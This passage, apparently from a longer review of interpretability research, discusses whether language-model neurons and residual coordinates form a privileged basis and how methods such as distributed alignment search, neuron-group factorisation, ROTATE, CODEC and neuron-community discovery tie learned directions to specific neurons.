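The first targets were coordinates of other language models. The team used 627 ordinary sentences to compare Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a second copy of itself, trained from a different random starting point. Native axes scored 0.27 on average, and random ones scored 0.25. The difference was small but positive in all 12 pairs. It was about as large for the second Pythia as for models with other designs, even though the two Pythias matched better overall, with a native score of 0.30.

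*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes independently trained transformers as differing by an essentially uniform random rotation of the residual stream. One fitted rotation was enough to transfer sparse autoencoder dictionaries from one model to another. If the relation between models were exactly random, rotating the axes again would not change the score. A drop of 0.02 suggests the relation is close to random but not completely so, and McCann's description may be a good approximation.

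The second set of targets came from human brains. In two experiments, participants read the same sentences while a scanner recorded activity in brain regions that process language. Random rotation reduced the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. Scores fell in all 12 models. The scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. These results used only the most reliable fifth of the small brain volumes measured. When the team used all the volumes in the language regions, the random, native and optimal scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment, and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. In both experiments, the native score was only about a third of the way from random to optimal.

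The last targets were linguistic properties: whether an invented word had the right ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a noun belonged to the stated category ("caterpillars, and other insects" as opposed to "caterpillars, and other gems"). The team also used people's ratings of how strongly words relate to each of six senses and of how pleasant, arousing and controllable their meanings are.

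| Target | Native score minus random score | Models with higher native scores | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Noun categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The optimal rotation beat the native axes in every model on every target, by a wide margin for linguistic properties. For a single target, this rotation turns one axis towards the direction that best predicts the target, much as a linear regression would. The gap therefore shows how much information is spread across coordinates and unavailable from any single one.

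One shared rotation for all the linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each. The tasks have only 23 targets in total, and the smallest models have 768 axes, so a single rotation can easily give each target its own axis even if those axes are not the model's true ones.

Differences in scale could make native axes look better than they are. If one coordinate has a much larger range than the others, it will dominate nearly every axis after a random rotation and obscure the other coordinates' signals. De Varda and colleagues left out tokens with extreme activations, which had inflated their results, and standardised each axis. If they standardised before rotating, scale cannot explain the difference between native and rotated axes, but their description leaves the order unclear.

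### Sparser readouts and growth during training

De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear regressions that predicted the linguistic properties from all the coordinates at once. They measured the kurtosis of the regression weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every model, kurtosis was higher with native axes than with random ones. A researcher can therefore read these properties from fewer coordinates with native axes than with random ones. The team suggested that encoding properties in fewer coordinates might reduce interference between features, but did not test this. Later layers of the model may also use the coordinates differently than the regressions do.

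To see when the preference for native axes appears, the team compared pairs of Pythia models, the same size but with different random starting points, at 29 points during training. Averaged over five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, the native score exceeded the random score by 0.003 before training, which was not significantly different from zero, and by 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000.

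In the four larger model sizes, both native and random scores peaked early in training, then fell and partly recovered, while the gap between them slowly widened. The gap therefore did not simply follow the overall similarity of the models.

A coordinate can match across models better than a random axis does without having one clear meaning. For example, a coordinate that responds to legal terms, French and full stops is polysemantic, but it is still a better match if similar combinations recur in other models. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they are better than random axes but far from the best available.

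### Why some axes might be privileged

The usual explanation for a privileged basis is the nonlinearity. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether such axes help a network perform. They trained 180 image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The classifiers rewarded for matching were more accurate in every layer comparison, and their advantage grew with depth. However, the alignment measure also depended on the whole population of neurons, so the networks trained to avoid the reference may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

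This explanation fits image classifiers and predicts the same for MLP neurons in language models, but it predicts no preference among residual coordinates. De Varda and colleagues cite a theory by Yamins and Nayebi (2026) that networks learning the same hard task converge on similar neurons, but that theory also relies on the nonlinearity.

The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, is another possible cause. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam, which is a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v. Apart from a small constant, it changes the weight by

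−η · m/√v,

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second, while Adam's first step changes both equally. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before the step and rotate back afterwards, gradient descent makes the same change as before, but Adam now changes only the first weight.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20–60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model sometimes took extreme values. If features had random directions, the coordinates of one activation vector should be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and a random rotation lowered it to almost exactly 3. After ruling out other causes, they attributed this alignment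 with the coordinate axes to the Adam optimizer.

The researchers first changed layer normalisation so that it no longer depended on the axes, but the extreme values remained. They then trained models that rotated each vector whenever it entered or left the residual stream. When every block used the same rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream but remained in the rotated axes that the blocks used for their computations. When every block used a different rotation, the effect almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so the special axes seem to be a side effect of training, not something a transformer needs.

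Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*, tested the optimiser's effect by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories to the same loss with two different optimisers. Adam raised kurtosis to more than 100 above the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis stayed at about that value with gradient descent and momentum, which does not depend on the axes, although training took roughly 16 times as many steps.

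This is strong evidence that Adam causes extreme coordinates in small models. It is weaker evidence about the effect de Varda and colleagues found, because they did not train models with different optimisers, and a coordinate can have extreme values without tracking anything that other models also track.

They suggest a third explanation that combines the other two. Adam also scales the updates to the weights that carry each MLP neuron's output into the residual stream. If a few neurons end up supplying most of a coordinate's input, the coordinate will respond to much the same things as those neurons. If different models develop similar MLP neurons, they would then develop similar residual coordinates too.

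| Explanation | Axes that should be privileged | Effect of an optimiser that ignores the axes |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | MLP neurons, but not residual coordinates | Little change |
| Adam | Residual coordinates too | Residual coordinates become arbitrary |
| Inheritance from MLP neurons | Residual coordinates that receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons | Weaker effect if each neuron's output is spread more evenly |

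The growth during training fits the second and third explanations but does not distinguish between them. The pattern was similar in Mamba, a type of language model without attention blocks, so attention is probably not the cause. A better test would be to train one model with Adam and another with an optimiser such as Muon, which, according to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), does not depend on the axes in the way Adam does. If the two models' residual coordinates were equally privileged, Adam could not be the main cause. To test inheritance, researchers could check whether the coordinates that match best across models are also the ones that a few MLP neurons dominate.

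Adam's dependence on the axes may also be useful. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) found that Adam trained transformers less well when the parameter space was randomly rotated. Elhage and colleagues saw no such loss, but they rotated only the vectors in the residual stream.

### When to read axes and when to read directions

These tests justify interpreting single neurons in image classifiers, because the neurons match far more concepts than random axes do, and retraining cannot make up for a change of axes before the nonlinearity. MLP neurons in language models also have a nonlinearity, which is a good reason to expect the same of them, but de Varda and colleagues' results are not direct evidence for it.

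Single residual coordinates are a much weaker choice. On average, the best-matching native coordinate accounts for about 7% of the variance in a coordinate of another model, compared with about 6% for the best random axis. These coordinates are not completely arbitrary, but researchers will learn much more from a direction fitted to the property they want to study. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that sparse autoencoder features had much better explanation scores than residual coordinates in the early layers of Pythia-70M.

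Marshall and Kirchner were therefore right to look beyond single neurons, but random projections are probably not the best complement to them, because they don't use information about the activations as principal components and fitted rotations do. Random projections may still reveal a layer's dominant signal, and they are a necessary baseline. Without one, de Varda and colleagues could not have told whether a score of 0.27 reflected anything about the native axes.

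## Methods that use neurons and directions together

A direction can show what a layer represents without showing which parts of the network compute it. A neuron is a definite part of the network, but it may contribute to many computations. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 fit directions to a particular purpose and tie them to particular neurons.

### From directions to the neurons that write them

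In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does not start at August and rotate six steps around a circle, even though earlier research had shown that language models arrange months, weekdays and hours in circles in activation space.

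To find where this happens, the team used distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions that together carry a quantity the researcher has specified, such as the starting month. The model reads two prompts, for example "two months after April" and "six months after October". If h₁ and h₂ are their residual stream vectors at the same layer, the method replaces h₁ with

h₁ + BBᵀ(h₂ − h₁).

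The columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors. The formula replaces the part of h₁ that lies in the subspace they span with the corresponding part of h₂, and leaves the rest of h₁ unchanged. If that subspace encodes the starting month, the model should answer "December", two months after October. Training adjusts B, but not the model, to make the expected answer as likely as possible. For each task, the team trained B on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others.

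They used 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and for plain sums such as "6+8=". At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP block of layer 18, copying the starting month gave the expected answer in 93% of tests, and copying the number of months to add did so in 97.5%. Right after the block, copying the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but copying the answer itself now worked in 85% of tests. This block therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

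The next step was to find the neurons responsible. For each neuron in the block, with output weights wᵢ, Feucht and colleagues computed how much of wᵢ lies in the subspace for the answer:

ω = ‖Bᵀwᵢ‖ / ‖wᵢ‖.

The score is 1 if the neuron writes entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it writes at right angles to it. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about √(16/4096), or 0.06, for a 16-dimensional subspace. For plain addition, 28 of the block's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold the team chose by eye. These 28 included all 16 neurons above the threshold for months, all 15 for weekdays, and 25 of the 26 for hours.

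The team then set some of the block's neurons to zero and left the other layers intact. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions that add at most one full cycle (7 days, 12 months or 24 hours), and on sums of two numbers up to 100.

| Task | All neurons | Only the 28 | All but the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
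| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the block's contribution to performance on these tasks. Accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

### How the 28 neurons add

To find out what these neurons write, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition. For a sum n and a period T, the probes predict sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T) from the residual stream. The two values give n's position on a circle, which repeats every T numbers. They focused on periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a base-10 number system.

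The 28 neurons divide into groups with these same periods. As the sum increases, a neuron in the period-10 group repeats its activations every 10 numbers, and its output weights lie largely in the plane of the period-10 circle. Each neuron in a group adds its own output vector, scaled by its activation, and the total points to roughly the right place on the circle. For 18 + 4, the groups should produce these angles:

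| Period | Angle for a sum of 22 | Angle between neighbouring sums |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 72° | 36° |
| 20 | 36° | 18° |
| 50 | 158.4° | 7.2° |
| 100 | 79.2° | 3.6° |

The period-100 circle could identify any sum up to 100 by itself, but neighbouring sums such as 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. The shorter periods separate neighbours much better. Removing just the two period-2 neurons moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers, which have the opposite parity.

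These are gated neurons, so each multiplies two readings of the residual stream, which is useful for combining two numbers. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the starting time with one vector and mainly the number of hours to add with the other. In one of them, the gate responds to starting times that are multiples of 5, and the other reading responds to numbers of hours that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

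The team used the learned subspaces to locate the computation and test what the layer had computed. When they copied the answer from a question about months into a plain sum, the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. The same test revealed the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model had answered wrongly, so many of the errors arise when the model converts the sum to a month. The team then used the neurons to find out how the model computes the sum. Someone who had looked only at the circle of months would probably have guessed the wrong algorithm.

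The account is incomplete. With only the 28 neurons active, most of the additional errors in plain addition involved two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. The neurons also explained less when the wording changed. On a question about the time of a flight, the model's accuracy fell from 39% to 20% with only the 28 neurons and to 23% without them. It is also unclear how the model numbers the weekdays, since one experiment fitted best with Monday as 5 and another with Saturday as 0. Steering the answer along the probe directions worked on average, but only after the team made the circles ten times their normal size, and it failed on some prompts. The study covers a single model and doesn't explain the conversion from 14 to February.

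The method also needs a hypothesis about which quantities the model computes. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* checks the result by ranking neurons without such a hypothesis or learned directions. The researchers multiplied each layer 18 neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They averaged the size of this product over 256 prompts per task and kept the 40 highest-ranked neurons.

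| Task | Neurons found from directions | Of these, in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 28 | 17 (60.7%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (76.9%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81.3%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

Forty neurons chosen at random would include, on average, fewer than 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons, so the overlap is far above chance. This is good evidence that the selection does not depend on the details of the subspace method. However, the two studies used the same model and prompts and share three authors, so this is not an independent replication. For plain addition, 23 of the top 40 neurons were not among the 28. Some of these may affect the prediction through directions outside the learned subspace.

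### Building directions from groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for directions without specifying in advance what they should represent. Their method finds groups of neurons that tend to be active together and makes each group into a direction. It starts from a matrix A of neuron activations, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices:

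A ≈ ZY.

Each column z of Z is a feature that assigns a weight to every neuron. Y records how strongly each feature is present in each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so features can be added but not subtracted, while the weights in Z can have either sign. This is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the features for Monday and Tuesday are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). A token with Monday at strength 2 has activations (4, 2, 0), and a token with both days at strength 1 has activations (4, 1, 1). The first neuron is active for both features, the second only for Monday, and the third only for Tuesday. The method is given only the activations and must infer the features and their strengths.

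It begins with random numbers and improves the two matrices in turn. With Y fixed, finding Z is close to an ordinary least-squares problem. With Z fixed, the method multiplies each entry of Y by a factor that is never negative. At each step, it keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in every feature, or about 143 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. To get the corresponding direction in the residual stream, one adds up the output weights of these neurons:

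f = W₂z.

An SAE limits how many features are active on a token, whereas this method limits how many neurons belong to a feature. Y also shows which tokens in the data contain each feature. However, an SAE can compute feature activations for any new text, while the factorisation gives strengths only for the texts used to fit it. For new sentences, Shafran and colleagues instead measured the cosine similarity between a feature and the activation vector.

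They fitted the features to just 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 concepts, and compared them with three alternatives in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B:

- features from large public SAEs trained on the outputs of MLP blocks;
- small SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences, with the same number of features;
- for steering only, the difference between the average activations on texts with and without a given concept.

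In the first test, GPT-4o-mini described each feature and wrote five sentences that matched the description and five that did not. More than 75% of the factorised features were more similar to the matching sentences than to the others. Overall, the factorised features did about as well as the public SAEs or better, and they outperformed the small SAEs.

In the second test, the team amplified a feature while the model continued the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and the team kept each feature's best result across seven strengths and both signs. The factorised features outperformed both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often did at least as well as the difference between averages, even though that method uses labelled examples. The scores were still low. In Llama, the combined score for concept and fluency ranged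 from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23.

These comparisons probably favour the factorisation. Two hundred sentences are very few for training an SAE, and Shafran and colleagues report that the small SAEs were unstable and sensitive to their settings. The public SAEs had to represent text of every kind, while the factorisation only had to represent 20 concepts. The steering test also didn't use random directions as a baseline, which matters because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random components could steer a model about as well as fully trained ones. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features at a time, so it's unclear whether the method would work with the many thousands that a large model may need.

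Combining the two views was most clearly useful for comparing the neurons in different features. The features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group in GPT-2 Large raised the scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of most other days. Examining only the seven separate directions would have missed the shared neurons, while studying a core neuron alone would not have explained how the model tells Monday from Tuesday.

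A wider test found similar structure elsewhere. Factorising the features again produced broader ones, and the test compared the tokens that each broad feature promoted most with those that its narrower components promoted most. In Llama, the broad feature's list contained 46% of the tokens from its components' lists, compared with 5% for randomly matched features. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

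### Splitting one neuron into several directions

If a neuron belongs to several groups, it may be useful to separate its roles. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* introduces ROTATE, a method that does this using only the model's weights. Like the simpler output-based method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, ROTATE multiplies one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, by the model's output matrix, U, to score every token in the vocabulary.

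The researchers suspected that high kurtosis in these scores, meaning that a few tokens stand out from the rest, suggests that a vector represents a single concept. They tested this on neurons that an earlier study had linked to specific concepts. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE therefore looks for vectors close to w that have higher kurtosis. It turns w into v = Qw, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, and adjusts Q to minimise

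−γ log(1 + kurtosis(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where kurtosis is relative to that of a normal distribution, and γ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term favours vectors that single out a few tokens. The cosine keeps v close to the original weights, because otherwise the search could settle on a vector unrelated to the neuron. The method then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, so that it doesn't find the same vector twice. After 50 rounds, it has 50 vectors, which the researchers call vocabulary channels.

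The team tested the channels on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They compared the channels with the features of a residual stream SAE that were most closely aligned with the same weight vector. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and from texts. The team then tested whether sentences written to match the description activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated sentences did. They also tested whether a judge model, shown a text that activates the neuron, could pick the matching channel's description from five options.

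| Test | ROTATE | SAE features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sentences activate the neuron more | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| Judge picks the right description | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better than the SAEs in every layer, but the SAEs were not trained to decompose weight vectors, so this comparison is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

The team also removed single channels from a neuron's input weights. The neuron's activation fell to near zero on texts assigned to the removed channel and barely changed on other texts. The assignment guarantees part of this difference, because each text went to the channel with which its residual stream vector had the largest dot product, and removing a channel subtracts a multiple of that dot product. But the assignment does not guarantee such a clean separation.

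For the output weights, the researchers inserted the neuron's vector into a prompt that leads the model to put the vector's content into words. Removing a channel made that channel's top tokens 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14–24% more frequent on average. This shows that the channels are separable within the weight vector, but not how much each one matters when the model processes ordinary text.

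ROTATE can find concepts that are missing from descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations. In the snow-and-dogs example, it could find a channel for dogs in the weights even if all the strongest texts were about snow. To test the method, the team combined the channel descriptions of 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into full neuron descriptions, and a judge model compared these with the descriptions by Choi and colleagues. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the judge preferred the new descriptions 63–69% of the time. Texts at these ranks are still far from typical. In a sample of 2 million tokens, the size the team used for its other tests, the 500th strongest activation is in the top 0.025%.

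ROTATE depends on the vocabulary being a good guide to what a weight vector means, and the researchers chose layers where this is most likely. Its advantage was smaller in an early layer of Gemma. ROTATE would probably also miss any information that a neuron writes for later layers but that doesn't correspond to a small set of tokens.

### Directions over contributions to the output

A neuron can be highly active without affecting the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore look for directions in neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations. Their method is called CODEC. The simplest measure of a neuron's contribution is

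cᵢ = hᵢ · ∂y/∂hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the neuron's activation and y is the output of interest, such as the score of the class an image classifier chooses. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0 contributes nothing, while one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of −2 contributes −2. In most of their experiments, Melander and colleagues used a more accurate version that combines gradients from several points between a baseline image and the real one.

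One study computed how much each channel in ResNet-50 contributed to the output for 50,000 images, then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the positive contributions. A channel applies the same detector at every position in the image. Each direction the SAE learned, called a mode, is a group of channels that tend to push the output up together. In the middle layers, these modes followed the image classes more closely than modes learned from activations did. They also gave better control over the network's output. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most relevant to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others.

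In the residual stream of ViT-B, an image transformer, the modes learned from activations tracked the classes more closely than those learned from contributions. But in the second half of the network, removing the units in the activation modes harmed performance on other classes more than on the target class. Removing the units in the contribution modes mainly harmed performance on the target class. A direction can therefore track a class without the network using it to recognise that class.

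Melander and colleagues also applied the method to models of the retina, where different combinations of modes accounted for changes in the visual pattern a cell was sensitive to. For language models, they only measured how long the contributions take to compute. For a 128-token text in Gemma-3n, which has 5.4 billion parameters, this took about 0.7 seconds with a simple gradient method and 8 seconds with the more accurate one. They did not train an SAE on the contributions, so the method's value for language models is still unknown.

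### Chosen and random directions

Marshall and Kirchner proposed interpreting neurons and random projections side by side, with a separate explanation for each. These four methods instead use directions that depend on data, weights or effects on the output, and random numbers at most initialize the fit. Each also links its directions to specific neurons, which a random projection cannot do.

Rough calculations suggest that random directions would do badly in the same roles. With a random subspace of 16 directions in place of the one Feucht and colleagues learned, nearly every neuron would score close to 0.06, and probably none would reach the threshold of 0.4. In a random direction through 14,336 neurons, the 1% of neurons with the largest weights account for only about 8% of the squared length, so keeping just those neurons, as Shafran and colleagues do, would produce a very different direction.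 A random vector is also unlikely to single out a few tokens. In OLMo-2, the kurtosis that ROTATE relies on was near zero before training and rose sharply early on.

Methods that choose their directions can find only what their setup allows. Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis, the factorisation depends on its sample of sentences, ROTATE depends on the vocabulary, and CODEC depends on the choice of output. Random projections don't require choices like these.

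None of the four studies tested whether explanations of neurons and directions together predict a model's output better than the same number of explanations of either kind alone. Feucht and colleagues came closest, since they used directions to select neurons, then measured how well the model performed with only those neurons.

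## How far neurons and directions explain a model's output

Marshall and Kirchner hoped that neurons and random projections together would bring researchers close to understanding the outputs of large models. Predicting when a unit activates is not enough for this, because it doesn't explain how the unit affects the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Choi and colleagues' automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John".

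A description can also be accurate for a unit that has little effect on the model's output. Huang and colleagues tried to change a model's answers through neurons chosen by explanation score. On all but one task, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random. To explain an output, researchers have to show that the units they have described produce it, usually by switching off the other units.

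### Faithfulness and completeness

Suppose a researcher thinks that a small circuit C makes a language model continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The first step is to choose a number m that measures this behaviour, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Let m(M) be the average of m over the test prompts for the intact model M, and m(C) the average when only the circuit works and all other units are ablated. Let m(C̄) be the average when the circuit is ablated and the rest works, and m(∅) the average when every unit is ablated. Then

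faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

A perfect circuit has faithfulness of 1 and completeness of 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name. If m is 4 in the intact model, 3.6 with only the circuit, 0.4 without the circuit and 0 with everything ablated, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. If a model has two groups of neurons that can each produce the full preference for "are", a circuit containing only one group has a faithfulness of 1, because it is a real mechanism for the preference. Its completeness, where lower is better, is also 1, because the other group still produces the full preference when the circuit is removed.

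A circuit can have good values on both measures and still behave differently from the model. The formulas use averages over prompts, so a circuit with a score difference of 6 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half gets the same faithfulness as one with a difference of 4 on every prompt. The score difference also compares only two words, so a circuit could match the model's difference while making a third word the most likely.

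### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used these measures to compare neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They tested the model on subject–verb agreement in four types of sentence, some with a distracting noun. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuits for each type and 40 other pairs to test them. The sentences in each pair differed in whether the verb's subject was singular or plural.

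To build a circuit, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to m and kept the k neurons with the highest estimates. A common way to get such an estimate is integrated gradients. If a neuron's activation is v on the original sentence and v′ on its counterpart, the estimate is

(v − v′) × (average gradient of m as the activation moves from v′ to v).

Averaging the gradient over several points helps because the gradient at a single point can be a poor measure of the neuron's effect, for example when that effect has levelled off there. Arora and colleagues averaged over 10 points, which takes 10 backward passes.

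Arora and colleagues also used a method called RelP, which needs only one gradient computation. RelP treats parts of each nonlinear function as constants when it computes the gradient. For example, a smoothed ReLU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, and RelP holds that factor at its current value. RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as gated neurons do, so that the contributions in each layer add up to the same total. These changes affect only the choice of neurons, and they tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

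Earlier circuit studies had compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP block's output, W₂h + b₂, which have no nonlinearity of their own. When Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations h instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. RelP removed that difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers also found small neuron circuits without using the paired sentences, which are unavailable for most real text.

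This result removes one reason to prefer SAE features, at least on a simple task with fixed sentence patterns. But a circuit made of MLP neurons doesn't explain how attention carries information about the subject to the verb's position. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

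In their second test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the team picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The team then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the descriptions. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

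The team also studied one "say a capital" neuron on 50 such questions. Changing only that neuron's activation made the model name the state instead of the capital in most cases. The descriptions of activations and the tests of the output support each other, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone. But the account includes only 23 of the 257 neurons, and the team chose those 23 because their descriptions made sense. The experiment shows that the model uses the intermediate step, but it doesn't show that these 23 neurons are enough to carry it out.

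### Finding groups of neurons without choosing a task

Researchers who choose which task to study can choose one that suits their method. To avoid this, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* starts from 10 million prompts taken from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, the team ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by activation times gradient at the last token and kept the top five in each layer. They linked two neurons if both were kept for the same prompt far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into communities of up to 128.

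The team tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. They measured each change in the model's prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the original probability of each possible next token and q is its probability after the intervention. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. For a model that was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 would mean that the token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 would mean that it fell to 50%.

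A community can span many layers, and the team tried every subset of them. For a prompt to count, the community had to pass three tests within the same subset:

- necessity: setting the community's neurons to zero changes the prediction by at least 0.7;
- sufficiency: setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero changes it by at most 0.2;
- layer necessity: setting the community and all the other neurons in those layers to zero changes it by at least 0.7.

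Without the test of layer necessity, any group of neurons would seem sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't depend on. When testing sufficiency and layer necessity, the team left untouched 17 "always-on" neurons, which had appeared in the top-five lists for more than a fifth of all prompts.

### Six neurons for "an"

One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the community, the top prediction is "crucial". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an".

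To test how often the community matters after "an", the team sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and intervened on one of the community's neurons in each of six layers.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

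The top token's average probability was initially 0.57, so removing the six neurons changed most predictions drastically. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons preserved most predictions. Removing the six therefore did more damage than removing all but ten. Some of the other neurons may raise the probability of words that don't fit after "an", and the six may normally outweigh that effect.

The six neurons partly duplicate each other. The team took 100 prompts on which the community had passed, removed the other neurons in those layers as before, and tried all 64 combinations of the six. The mean divergence was 4.56 with none of them and 0.06 with all six. Keeping only one neuron, in layer 14, reduced it to 0.68, and adding one from layer 5 reduced it to 0.07. But removing any single neuron from the six, even the layer 14 neuron, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing both the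 layer 14 and layer 5 neurons raised it to 0.65, and also removing one from layer 12 raised it to 2.20.

A researcher who tested these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. This redundancy may partly explain why changing a single neuron never changed the answer in Huang and colleagues' tests. Some communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

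### How much of ordinary text the communities cover

At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. The share is lower if a single community must account for several layers or contain fewer neurons.

| Requirement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 layer | 10.3% |
| At least 4 layers | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| At least 1 layer, with no more than 16 neurons | 6.7% |

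Some of this coverage does not depend on how the neurons are grouped. In a smaller experiment, the team shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, and the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real communities. A shuffled group can pass if it includes one neuron that is sufficient on its own, so the 2.9% is not necessarily due to chance.

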